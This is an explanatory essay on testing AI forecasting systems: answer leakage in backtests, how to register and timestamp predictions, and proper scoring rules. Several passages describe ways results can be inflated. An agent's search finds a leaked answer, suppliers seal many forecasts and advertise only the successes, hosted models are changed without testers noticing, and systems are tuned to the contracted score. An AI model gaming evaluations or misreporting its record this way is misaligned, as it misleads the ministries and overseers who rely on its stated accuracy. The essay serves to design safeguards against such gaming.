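A mediocre score on a retrospective test is compatible with a lot of leakage. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) let five AI agents search the open web for the answers to questions that had already resolved, and the agents still scored only 48 to 69 out of 100. Some pages had vanished, some searches missed the right page, and sometimes an agent found the answer but misread or distrusted it. The AIA Forecaster did worse than the prices on busy prediction markets, where people bet on events, but this is weaker evidence against leakage than it seems.

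A better defence of backtests is that they let testers put the same questions to every system. Murphy (2026) reports in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* that differences in question difficulty accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in scores. This supports Wang and colleagues' complaint that live scores from different periods are not comparable.

Leaks can distort a ranking unless they help every system equally. In the test by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 read less than one page per question, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read the most. Leaked answers in search results would help the models that read more, and leaked answers in training data would help those with the latest cutoffs.

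### Replaying the past

Several groups have built replay systems, which are backtests designed to close these leaks. One such system, Hindcast by Ye and colleagues, uses a frozen copy of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. The software compares each item's timestamp with the forecast date before the model can read it. They tested nine models, all older than the questions, on 216 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine, in the best case from 0.234 to 0.179.

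The archive is well sealed against later information, but the outcomes influenced which questions were included. Ye and colleagues wanted questions that Reddit users had discussed, so they had a language model search the archive for evidence on each side. They kept only the questions for which it found strong evidence for the outcome that later occurred. As Wang and colleagues object, this favours questions that the archive already answers. A live forecaster also meets questions on which the available evidence points to the wrong answer, most of which Hindcast leaves out. Its results can show which models make better use of good evidence, but they probably overstate how much search helps.

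FABench, Wang and colleagues' environment, combines an archive with the live web. The archive holds about 20 million news pages saved by a web crawler before 1 July 2026 and old versions of Wikipedia articles, and its ranking uses nothing from after that date. A language model screens each live page without access to the question or the answer, and withholds the page if it contains later information or if the timing is unclear. It withheld 16 per cent of some 300,000 pages. When the researchers had it review about 3,000 pages again with more effort, it changed its decision on 4 per cent, and only 14 of the pages it had let through disclosed later information.

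The archive also helps check whether the web search leaked answers. With the archive alone, models got about four fifths of the improvement they got with the archive and the web together, so most of the benefit of search in this test cannot have come from leaked pages. All eight models did slightly better with screened web search alone than with the archive alone. This may be because the web search found useful company and government pages that the archive lacked, or because a few leaks survived the screening, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

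OracleProto, by Ma and colleagues, lets models search the live web but applies three controls. It admits a question only if the model's recorded knowledge cutoff comes before the forecast date, it sets the search engine's date limit itself, and it uses a second model to remove any search result that mentions later events. The second model isn't given the question or the answer. The researchers ran four models on the same 300 questions with different controls switched on and scored the results out of 100.

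| Model | No search | Date limit and content filter | Date limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45 | 56 | 72 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41 | 58 | 73 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42 | 61 | 73 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41 | 59 | 72 |

Removing the content filter raised the scores by 13 to 16 points, more than the 11 points that separated the best from the worst of 27 model configurations in the main benchmark. A reader therefore cannot tell much from a score without knowing how the testers filtered the search results. Leakage accounts for only part of the increase. The filter discarded nearly 60 per cent of the search results, including legitimate forecasts and announcements of scheduled events, so the middle column probably understates what the models could have done at the time.

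Ma and colleagues then audited 10,000 of the results that had passed the filter and found later facts in 137 of them, or 1.37 per cent. Murphy uses a similar set of defences and reports 1.5 per cent. These rates are per search result, and a model reads several results for each question, so the risk per question is higher. In the comparison above, an average of 6.2 to 7.6 results per attempt survived the filter, depending on the model. If leaks were spread evenly, the chance of at least one among seven results would be 1 − 0.9863^7, or about 9 per cent, though many of these leaks would be irrelevant to the question.

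One answer in OracleProto leaked even though the filter worked, because it was published before the question's recorded resolution date. The question, about the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix, had a resolution date of 8 June, so models could read anything published up to 7 June, including a race report from that day that named all three. One version of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex found the report and was right in all three attempts, while another version answered without searching and got all three drivers wrong every time. An auditor should therefore look up when the answer first became public rather than rely on the official resolution date.

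The Agentic Time Machine, by Chai and colleagues, also filters the live web, but its filter is given the correct answer and blocks anything that reveals it. On 61 questions, the scores of the five agents tested fell by 25 to 37 points when the researchers switched the filter on. One question was about the highest price of Apple's shares on 23 January 2026. Without the filter, an agent gave the exact price, $249.41, in all three attempts. With the filter on, the same agent answered $250.90, $250.92 and $252.40, which look like real forecasts.

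The researchers checked a sample of the filter's decisions by hand. The filter missed 2 of 26 leaks in search results and none of 41 in full pages, but about a quarter of the pages it blocked were harmless. One was a *Variety* article that predicted, before the announcement, that the film *Bugonia* would get an Oscar nomination for best picture. The filter blocked the article because the prediction was correct, and might have kept it had the prediction been wrong. Such a filter removes good forecasts more readily than bad ones, so the evidence that remains depends on the outcome. Here this puts the agents at a disadvantage, which makes an inflated score less likely, but the test still differs from a real forecast.

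| System | What the model can read | What can still leak or distort |
|---|---|---|
| Hindcast | Frozen Reddit archive | Choice of questions depends on the outcome |
| FABench | Frozen news archive and screened web pages | Some questions written with outcomes visible; occasional pages missed in screening |
| OracleProto | Live web with a date limit and content filter | About 1.4% of results; answers published before the resolution date |
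| Agentic Time Machine | Live web with a filter that uses the answer | Occasional missed leaks; correct forecasts blocked |

All four depend on the models' training data containing none of the outcomes, which outsiders cannot verify. Ma and colleagues add that a company running a model on its own servers could update it or give it hidden access to search without the testers noticing. An archive also has to be large to be realistic. FABench's news archive helped little with questions about technology, health and culture, where the decisive information was often on company or regulators' websites.

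### Whether backtest scores predict live scores

Any leaks left in a careful backtest would matter less if systems that did well in it reliably did well afterwards. Chai and colleagues have the most direct evidence on this. They compared scores under the Agentic Time Machine with scores from one week in May 2026 on FutureX, a live benchmark that issues new questions weekly. The correlation was 0.92 out of a possible 1, and they conclude that the replay is a reliable substitute for live testing.

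There is too little data to support that conclusion. The 11 points in the comparison come from only five methods, because three of them appear three times each with the same live score. Four of the five use the same underlying model, GPT-5.4. Five independent points with a correlation of 0.92 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.99. The paper's own system, which had the best backtest score, later ranked between first and sixth in four consecutive weeks on FutureX, but that is one more result for one system.

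A high correlation between backtest and live scores would show that the backtest ranks systems in roughly the right order, but every score could still be too good by the same amount. A hospital or ministry that plans to act on a stated probability needs the scores themselves to be accurate as well. To test both, evaluators would have to freeze a varied group of systems, publish their backtest scores, and then run them on live questions. With 20 unrelated systems, a measured correlation of 0.92 would put the true value between about 0.81 and 0.97. The difference between the average backtest score and the average live score would estimate the inflation, provided the two sets of questions were equally hard.

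## Turning advice into registered, timestamped predictions

Live forecasts avoid the leaks that trouble backtests, but advice seldom arrives as a list of forecasts. Someone first has to find the claims in it that an outcome could confirm or refute. Suppose a health ministry's AI adviser writes the following paragraph in early December 2026. (The ministry, the advice and the figures are invented.)

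> Flu will probably overwhelm hospitals in the north this winter, and the vaccine supplier is likely to deliver late. Opening 400 extra beds should keep emergency waits below last year's. The alternative is to postpone planned surgery, but patients who have already waited a year should come first.

| Part of the advice | Kind | Can an outcome settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Flu will probably overwhelm hospitals in the north | Prediction | Yes, once someone defines "overwhelm" |
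| The supplier is likely to deliver late | Prediction | Yes, given the contract's date and quantity |
| 400 extra beds should keep waits below last year's | Conditional forecast | Only if the ministry opens the beds |
| The alternative is to postpone planned surgery | Option | No |
| Patients who have waited a year should come first | Value judgement | No |

The third claim is a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an outcome if some other event happens or a decision is made. It will go unscored if the ministry leaves the beds closed. Even if the ministry opens them and waiting times fall, nobody can tell from the score whether the beds were the cause.

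Words such as "probably" and "likely" have to become numbers. The system should state the numbers when it writes the advice, because a number requested a week later may reflect news from that week. The log should also keep the original sentence. If a minister reads "will probably overwhelm" and the log records 55 per cent, the score will be based on a more cautious prediction than the one the minister read.

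### The parts that no outcome can settle

One objection is that a prediction record tests only the first few rows of this table. An adviser may be most useful when it thinks of an option that officials had missed, which the record doesn't measure. If ministries chose suppliers by their scores, suppliers would also have a reason to neglect everything that isn't scored.

Some vague claims can be broken into testable ones. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* suggest replacing "Will the US decline as a world power?" with questions about whether the country will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050, whether the dollar will lose its status as the leading reserve currency, and whether public debt will rise above 200 per cent of GDP. This works only to the extent that the narrower questions cover the original one. The United States could,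 for example, avoid all three outcomes and still lose much of its influence.

Reasons often contain predictions too. If the adviser expects a bad winter because the vaccine is a poor match for this year's strain, the ministry can register a question about the vaccine's measured effectiveness. If the vaccine turned out to work well, a correct forecast of admissions would look less impressive.

Evaluators can also grade the reasoning separately. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) describes a test that scores forecasts with fixed formulas and free-text answers with a rubric, which includes whether the proposed methods are new. For example, a predicted publication date scores e^(−0.1d), where d is the error in months, so a date six months off scores about 0.55. The paper reports that skill in scientific reasoning did not reliably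 carry over to forecasting. A ministry therefore shouldn't trust a forecast because its explanation reads well, and it probably shouldn't take a good forecasting record as evidence that the explanations are sound.

None of this helps with the last row, because no outcome can show that patients who have waited a year should come first. Ministers have to answer for that judgement. The objection holds for options and values. The keeper of a record should at least publish how much of the advice the record leaves out, which is two of the five parts in this paragraph.

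### From a bad question to a good one

A usable question specifies an event, a threshold, a source and a deadline, and gives rules for void and disputed cases. A quick check is Tetlock's "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitely whether the event happened. "Will flu overwhelm northern hospitals?" fails because "overwhelm" is undefined.

People who bet money on their questions also leave terms undefined. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell food made mainly of a cultured animal product for less than $100. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear what counted as "regularly", as selling or as a restaurant, and an arbiter had to decide.

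Here is the flu question after rewriting.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and threshold | In at least one week, hospitals in the Northern region have a daily average of more than 1,200 beds occupied by patients with laboratory-confirmed flu |
| Period | The 12 weeks from Monday 7 December 2026 to Sunday 28 February 2027 |
| Source | The ministry's weekly hospital report, using the first figure published for each week |
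| Fallback | The regional health authority's own count, if the ministry has published no figure for a week by 31 March 2027 |
| Void | Both sources lack figures for more than two of the 12 weeks, whatever the other weeks show |
| Ruling | Two statisticians who have not seen the forecasts rule by 14 April 2027; a third decides if they disagree |
| Purpose | To warn the ministry if flu will fill more beds than it can free without postponing surgery |

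The threshold is 1,200 because hospitals in this invented region can free up to that many beds without postponing operations, so a forecast about it bears on the minister's decision. A threshold of 300 would be easier to forecast but would not help the minister decide.

The void rule applies regardless of the figures for the published weeks. If it applied only when no published week exceeded 1,200, missing data would remove some "no" answers but never a "yes", and a system that always predicted trouble would look better than it was.

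Under Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, questions should use absolute dates, since readers may not know when someone wrote "this winter". Question writers should also decide whether they want to forecast what a source will publish or what is true. The ministry wants the truth about its beds, so it needs a fallback source. The checklist warns against questions that depend on somebody using particular words, such as when a losing candidate will concede. "Will the minister admit that hospitals are overwhelmed?" has the same problem, because people under pressure choose vague words.

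The headline question should match the full criteria. According to a comment in *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a market on American government debt on the prediction exchange Kalshi had criteria that didn't match its headline question, and many traders lost money. An official who skims a log of forecasts could be misled in the same way.

### Void and disputed cases

Even carefully written questions sometimes can't be resolved, and Metaculus doesn't score those. It calls a question "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, and "annulled" if the facts are clear but the question didn't provide for them or rested on a false assumption.

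Metaculus has historically had to void about 8 per cent of its questions, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work for FutureSearch, the company behind the forecast on respiratory infections, and built a system in which AI agents write questions and later resolve them. An expert checked 100 of the system's questions by hand and found three that should have been voided. A US government shutdown had stopped the data for one, and the sources named in the other two never published the required figures. The researchers estimate that about 4 per cent of the system's questions should be voided, with a plausible range of 1 to 8 per cent.

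The registration has to state the grounds for voiding a question, because anyone who voids questions after the outcomes are known could remove embarrassing ones. *CruxBench* (2026) requires its AI resolver to mark a question as unresolvable if the event or data went unreported, the criteria are unclear, the evidence is indirect, or sources conflict. This discourages guessing, but it can favour "yes" answers. Journalists mostly report things that happen, so voiding unreported events would remove more "no" answers than "yes" answers. For questions about such events, the question's author should write that no report by the ruling date means "no".

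Too little caution in automated rulings is also a problem. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, three Gemini 3 Pro agents first ruled on the 1,499 questions and would have voided none of them. All five voids came from Claude Opus 4.5, which ruled when the three disagreed. Gemini tended to accept snippets from Google without checking whether the question allowed that source. The automated rulings were wrong on four of the 100 questions checked by hand, which is enough to matter when two systems have similar scores.

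People disagree about whether wording or intention should decide a disputed case. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract and follows the text wherever it can. *Systematizing Epistemics*, a discussion of principles for resolving forecasts, favors intention when the text is ambiguous. For an advisory system, wording is the safer guide because a supplier with a contract at stake can always argue about what the author meant. As a compromise, the "purpose" row in the flu question records the intention in advance, for use only where the text gives no answer.

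Rulings can also be mistaken, so a record needs a way to correct them. Metaculus sometimes re-resolves a question when it finds an error. For the questions it considers most important, it can name an individual or a "resolution council" in advance to make the ruling.

### Choosing questions that match real decisions

The supplier should not choose the questions. Suppose an adviser averages a Brier score of 0.05 on routine questions and 0.22 on contested ones, and 70 per cent of the ministry's decisions depend on contested questions. A representative record would average 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.22, or about 0.17. If the supplier fills 80 per cent of the record with routine questions, the average will be 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.22, or about 0.08, even though every forecast is genuine.

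Officials who use the advice know which uncertainties could change a decision, so they should help to set thresholds. But they may prefer to avoid questions that could embarrass them. It is safer for an audit office to list every piece of advice the system gave in a month and draw a random sample. Two people then independently mark the resolvable claims in each sampled document, compare their lists, and convert all the claims, or a fixed number drawn by lot, into predictions. If contested decisions are rare but important, the office can sample more of them and correct for this afterwards, using weights it registered in advance.

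AI can do much of the drafting. Bosse and colleagues began with 2,500 "seeds", short texts that suggest a subject: 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500 share index. An agent searched the web before proposing up to seven rough questions per seed, because without a search the models invented sources and asked about events that had already been rescheduled. Another agent added precise criteria. Further agents graded each question, and only questions with the top grade for quality, clarity and resolvability were kept. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 of 14,073 questions remained.

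Outside forecasters reviewed 149 of the questions that passed the pipeline's filters and accepted about 75 per cent. They judged 17 per cent trivial or uninteresting and 8 per cent flawed. The pipeline discards nine in ten questions, but people still need to check the ones it keeps.

The seed documents determine which topics a record covers. News articles produced 121 questions about diplomacy over the war in Gaza, 8 per cent of the total, and these are of little use to a health ministry. A ministry would use its own advice documents as seeds. It would also have to count what the filters removed, because the claims that are hardest to resolve may come from the hardest decisions.

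How good a result is also depends on the pool from which the cases were picked. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) tests a tool that predicts which medical research topics will take off. A topic counts as a "champion" if its yearly number of papers triples within three years and reaches 100. In a retrospective test, 85 of the tool's 120 picks were champions. Picking 120 topics at random would have yielded about 2 champions from all the topics tracked, or about 27 from the shortlist the tool chooses from. Both baselines are legitimate, but the second is the better test of the final choice. Gracia therefore registers the pool of candidates along with the list.

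### What to register

Before the first outcome, the keeper of the record should fix all of the following:

- the full list of questions, including their resolution rules and how they were sampled
- the exact model version and its settings
- the prompts, including any hidden instructions the keeper controls
- the tools, such as search engines, and the limit on computing time or cost
- the documents the system retrieved
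- the forecasts, with the time of each
- the scoring rule, the baseline and the treatment of missing forecasts

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) recommends including much the same information in any dated forecast about AI, along with the "judge", the person or model that grades the outcome. A customer who rents a model over the internet can record only its version name and the date, and has to trust the developer not to change the model.

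A prediction record can easily become hard to interpret when the tool changes versions. Gracia has sealed six lists, with results due in 2029 and 2030. The first four came from variants of the tool, and only the fifth and sixth test the exact version that scored 85 out of 120. If Gracia had not disclosed this, readers would have assumed that all six tested the same version.

Saving the retrieved documents matters because sources change. Gracia reran the same program for June 2025 after routine updates to the medical database PubMed. The program chose the same 20 topics, but eight changed places in the ranking. Without a saved copy of the data, nobody could have reproduced the original ranking.

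Documents and forecasts also need separate timestamps. Bosse and colleagues saved their web research in October 2025 so that models released later could forecast from the same material. Gemini 3 Pro came out near the end of the year. Given GPT-5's research and told it was October, it got the best score, 0.134. This fairly compares how well models use the same evidence. But if a question's outcome was already known when Gemini ran, its answer counts as a backtest result, even though the documents were gathered in advance.

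A ministry can register the scoring software along with the scoring rule. Gracia's *Hard to Fool* (2026) describes a system for testing investment strategies that lets researchers lock a specification and the code that will compute the verdict before the data exist. The code won't run until the required data arrive, and it evaluates each campaign only once. Gracia also wrote down in advance how to read each possible result. For example, if the sealed lists do no better than chance, the earlier success was "a retrospective artefact".

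The way missing forecasts are scored can decide a close comparison. Suppose one system answers 80 of 100 questions with an average Brier score of 0.15 and declines the rest, while another answers all 100 and averages 0.16. If only answered questions count, the first system wins. If the rule replaces each missing forecast with 50 per cent, the first system's average becomes 0.17 and it loses. For an adviser, the most sensible replacement is usually the baseline forecast, because officials would have had to use it when the system declined. The log should also include crashes and timeouts, or whoever keeps it could pass off an unwelcome answer as a technical fault.

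### Sealing the record

The keeper now has to prove that all this existed before the outcomes. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) sets out the main methods. It begins with a "digital safety-deposit box", a service that stores a dated copy of each document. But the service could read the documents, would need a lot of storage, might lose or misdate a document, and could conspire with a client to give one a false date.

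A cryptographic hash function removes the first two problems. It turns a file of any length into a short string, often called a fingerprint, which anyone can compute from the file. It is infeasible to find two different files with the same fingerprint. SHA-256, the function most recent systems use, produces 64 characters. *Easy Cryptographic Timestamping of Files* gives the example of the line "I have a secret.", whose fingerprint begins 7306a744. Changing a single letter would give an entirely different string. The forecaster publishes the fingerprint now and the file later, and readers check that they match.

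Short forecasts can be guessed from their fingerprints. If a forecast is a whole percentage and the wording around it is known, there are only 101 possible files, and an outsider could quickly compute all their fingerprints and see which one matches. To prevent this, the forecaster adds a salt, a random string that stays secret until the forecast is opened. Gracia uses salts of 16 bytes, which have about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. If the forecaster loses the salt, nobody can later verify the forecast.

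The choice of hash function matters too. To show that an old function, MD5, was no longer safe, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) prepared 12 documents with the same MD5 fingerprint, each naming a different winner of the 2008 US presidential election, including Barack Obama, John McCain and Paris Hilton. In November 2007 they published the fingerprint in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* and announced that they had used a PlayStation 3 games console to predict the next president. MD5's successor, SHA-1, has also been broken.

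The keeper can have the fingerprint dated by sending it to a timestamping authority. *RFC 3161* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) sets the internet standard for this. Without seeing the file, the authority adds the time and a serial number to the fingerprint, signs the result and returns it as a token. Under the standard, the token must not name the requester, so a forecaster who wants credit should put their name in the file before hashing it.

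A dishonest authority could still sign a false time. Haber and Stornetta addressed this by linking the tokens, with each one including data from the one before. To backdate a document, the authority would have to insert it into a chain whose later links other clients already hold, so it would need to forge a chain long enough that even the most suspicious challenger would stop checking before reaching the end.

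Publishing the fingerprint widely makes forgery harder still. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) proposed combining fingerprints in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on until one remains, which could be printed in a newspaper advertisement. To prove that a document was included, its owner needs only the fingerprints that were combined with it along the way, which number 20 for a million documents. The free service OpenTimestamps does the same today and puts the final fingerprint in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger with copies on computers around the world. *Timestamping through the Singularity* mentions 90,000 fingerprints waiting for one entry, and each owner would need a proof of about 17 steps. Services that submit one batch a day fix the time only to the day, which is precise enough for a question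 about February but not for one that resolves the same afternoon.

Some predictions will last longer than the cryptography that protects them. Bayer and colleagues showed that an owner can renew a timestamp by using a better method to stamp both the document and its old certificate before the old method fails. They also corrected their earlier advice to renew the certificate alone, which doesn't work if somebody learns to make two documents with the same fingerprint.

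A prediction record grows every day, so it also needs protection against deletions. In an append-only log, each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before. The system in *Hard to Fool* keeps such a log of every trial and crash, and stops if anyone edits, removes or reorders an entry. But a keeper who controls the whole log could rebuild it with new fingerprints. Bayer and colleagues had already suggested sending the latest fingerprint to an outside service at regular intervals, so that the keeper can't rewrite any entry made before the last fingerprint was sent.

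*Foresight Arena* uses a blockchain instead of a record keeper. AI agents submit salted hashes of their forecasts before a deadline and reveal the forecasts afterwards, and a program on the blockchain computes the scores. The hashes hide the forecasts, so no agent can copy another's before the deadline. The published scores for five named models come from a simulation, so they illustrate the method but don't measure how well those models forecast.

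Sealing each entry separately lets a forecaster open one while the others stay secret. Gracia's last two lists have a separate salt and fingerprint for each of their 20 positions for this reason, and intelligence agencies would need something similar. But separate sealing also lets a forecaster open only the successes. The registration should therefore state the number of entries and when all of them must be opened, at least to an auditor. Any that stay closed should receive the worst possible score (1 on the Brier scale).

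### The broker with 1,024 newsletters

In general, a timestamp like Haber and Stornetta's is evidence only that nobody has backdated the document. It doesn't show who wrote it or how many other documents the same person stamped that day.

An old story about a Baltimore stockbroker shows why this matters. The broker starts 1,024 newsletters that each predict every week whether a certain share will rise or fall. In the first week, half predict a rise and half a fall. The broker drops the 512 that were wrong and splits the remaining 512 in the same way.

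| After week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletters with a perfect record | 512 | 256 | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The readers of the last newsletter have seen ten correct predictions in a row. Someone guessing would manage that about once in 1,024 attempts, and the broker made 1,024 attempts. Timestamps would make the fraud more convincing, because the broker could seal all 1,024 possible sequences of ten predictions before the first week, open only the correct one, and pass every check.

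The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg looked for a real case of the trick and found none. The nearest was a 2008 television programme in which the magician Derren Brown sent different horse-racing tips to thousands of people until one was convinced that the system couldn't fail. But in *Betting On Math*, Ellenberg describes a similar practice that is legal. Investment companies start many funds privately, open the successful ones to the public and quietly close the others. Once open, the funds earn about as much as the median fund. An AI supplier could do the same without intending to deceive, by sealing forecasts from many prompts and model versions and later advertising the best.

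The trick fails if the broker has to register all 1,024 sequences as one record and open every one. Readers will then see that exactly half the calls were right each week. They will also find one perfect sequence, 10 with nine correct calls and 45 with eight, just as guessing would produce, so they will have no reason to pay for the perfect one.

This works only if the broker can't register the sequences as 1,024 separate records under different names. *Foresight Arena* presents its records as impossible to report selectively, but anyone can join with a new blockchain address, so one person could run 1,024 agents despite the limit of one submission per agent per round. Gracia's tool has a similar gap in principle, since someone could register a hundred secret lists on the Bitcoin ledger instead of six. But Gracia has publicly announced the six lists and the years of their verdicts, which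 makes it hard to substitute a seventh.

A ministry can close the gap by requiring suppliers to identify themselves and declare every system they have entered. It can also count only the forecasts made after it chooses a system, as in the example of the 20 equally good suppliers.

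## Scoring probabilities once outcomes are known

After the ministry has opened its sealed forecasts and the statisticians have ruled on the outcomes, someone has to score the forecasts. The choice of formula matters because, under some plausible formulas, a system can expect a better score if it overstates its confidence.

### Why honest probabilities score best

Suppose the health ministry's adviser estimates a 70 per cent chance that flu patients will fill more than 1,200 beds. Call this estimate q and the probability it reports p. If the estimate is right, the Brier score will be (1 − p)² with probability q, and p² with probability 1 − q. The expected score is therefore:

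q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

If an adviser estimates a probability of q and reports p, its expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term, which is 0.21 when q is 0.3 or 0.7, doesn't depend on the report. The first is zero if the adviser reports its estimate and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is proper. As Hoessly (2025) explains in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, an error of a given size raises the expected score by the same amount wherever it falls on the scale. An error of 10 percentage points adds 0.01, and an error of 20 points adds 0.04.

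The logarithmic score, which goes back at least to I. J. Good in 1952, penalizes a forecast by minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If an event has probability q and the forecast gives it probability p, the expected penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it. The expected penalty is therefore lowest when p equals q, so this score is also proper.

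The table shows what the adviser should expect from four different reports if the true chance is 70 per cent.

| Reported probability | Brier score | Log penalty | Accuracy | Average gap between forecast and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.22 | 0.63 | 70% | 0.46 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 70% | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 70% | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | Infinite | 70% | 0.30 |

Accuracy counts a forecast as right if it was on the correct side of 50 per cent. All four reports are on the same side, so they have the same expected accuracy, and the adviser gains nothing by giving the honest one. A score is "strictly proper" if every dishonest report does worse on average than the honest one. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), Gneiting and Raftery class accuracy as proper only in the weaker sense that no dishonest report does better. That is too weak when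 a ministry will act on the adviser's probabilities.

The last column is a worse measure because an adviser trying to minimise it would round 70 per cent up to 100. It measures the distance between the forecast and the outcome without squaring it. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, lists an equivalent formula, the linear score, among the improper scores still in use.

### The price of a confident error

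The penalties under the Brier and log scores differ most when a system is nearly certain that an event will happen and it doesn't.

| Stated probability | Brier score | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | Infinite |

The infinite penalty makes sense because adding log penalties is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, as *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) points out. A forecaster who gave 80, 60 and 90 per cent to three independent events that all happened gave 43 per cent to the whole series. If one of those probabilities had been zero, the product would be zero too, and no number of later successes could raise it.

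An uncapped log score is too harsh for a public record, because one typing error could outweigh a thousand good forecasts. Most people who use the log score therefore cap the penalty. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) limits every forecast to between 0.1 and 99.9 per cent, which caps the penalty at about 6.9. The registration should state the cap, since it determines how much a single badly wrong forecast can count.

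Turtel and colleagues also found that the choice of proper score matters when developers train a model on it. They trained copies of gpt-oss-120b on the same 7,076 questions, rewarding each copy with a different proper score, and tested them on 965 others. The copy trained on the log score was the best calibrated. Its stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 6 for the copy trained on the Brier score and 11 for the untrained model. The Brier-trained copy had the best Brier score, but the margin was small (0.1648 to 0.1653), and a second training run could easily reverse it. Still, a supplier can tune a system to whichever score is in the contract, which is one reason to publish more than one score.

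### Taking a Brier score apart

An average Brier score of 0.175 could come from a system that distinguishes likely events from unlikely ones well but gives probabilities that are too extreme, or from one that distinguishes them poorly but gives suitably cautious probabilities. Suppose an AI adviser made 100 forecasts using only three probabilities.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
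|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 40% | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| 80% | 25 | 15 | 60% |
| All | 100 | 30 | 30% |

Within each row, the average Brier score is (p − f)² + f(1 − f), the same formula as before with the observed frequency f in place of the estimate. Averaging this over the rows and rearranging gives three parts.

- Calibration error is the average of (p − f)². Only the 80 per cent row is off, so it comes to 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01.
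- Resolution is the average squared distance between each row's frequency and the overall 30 per cent: 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.1² + 0.25 × 0.3² = 0.045.
- Uncertainty is the score of someone who gives every event the overall frequency: 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

The Brier score is calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty, or 0.01 − 0.045 + 0.21 = 0.175. Resolution, more clearly called "separation", measures how well the system separates likely events from unlikely ones. It has nothing to do with ruling on a question. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) notes that a system scores better than a constant forecast of the overall frequency only if its separation is larger than its calibration error.

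Calibration error is the easier fault to correct. If events that the adviser puts at 80 per cent keep happening 60 per cent of the time, officials can read "80" as "60", and the score improves to 0.165. They can't make a similar correction if the adviser gives the same probability to events that happen and events that don't.

But better-calibrated probabilities are not always more helpful to the people who see them. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancer. They all practised with the same image classifier, which was right 94 per cent of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy, another saw corrected probabilities, and a third saw only its verdicts. When the novices later worked alone, only those who had seen the original probabilities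 had become better calibrated. Beginners tend to be overconfident, and the corrected probabilities were close to certainty for most images.

The parts of the score can also show that an apparent improvement comes from the questions. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six language models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions without letting them search. Claude Opus's score improved from 0.207 on questions resolved by the end of 2024 to 0.193 on those resolved from mid-2025, even though its separation fell from 0.048 to 0.034. The score improved because calibration error fell from 0.023 to 0.012 and because the newer questions had more lopsided outcomes, which reduced the uncertainty term from 0.233 to 0.215. Compared with always forecasting the overall frequency in each period, the model's advantage shrank slightly, from 11 to 10 per cent.

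Real systems use many more than three probabilities, so analysts group similar ones into bins. According to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), the three parts then add up exactly only if each forecast is replaced with its bin's average. Different bins can give different results, so the registration should specify which bins to use. Hebling Vieira's version in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) avoids bins by using only the averages and spreads of forecasts and outcomes and the correlation between them.

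### Equal scores, different decisions

Two systems can tie on all three parts and still differ in value to a doctor. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* gives an example, applied here to 1,000 images, half of them cancerous. System A gives a third of the images a 0 or 100 per cent chance of cancer, and is right every time. It gives the rest 50 per cent. System B gives half the images 79 per cent and the other half 21 per cent. Both systems are perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.167.

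Suppose a missed cancer is three times as bad as a needless biopsy, so that a biopsy is worthwhile when the risk of cancer is above 25 per cent. With System A, doctors would biopsy everyone except the patients it had cleared, missing no cancers and doing 333 needless biopsies. With System B, they would do 106 needless biopsies but miss 106 cancers. Together, these harms are as bad as 423 needless biopsies, so System A is better.

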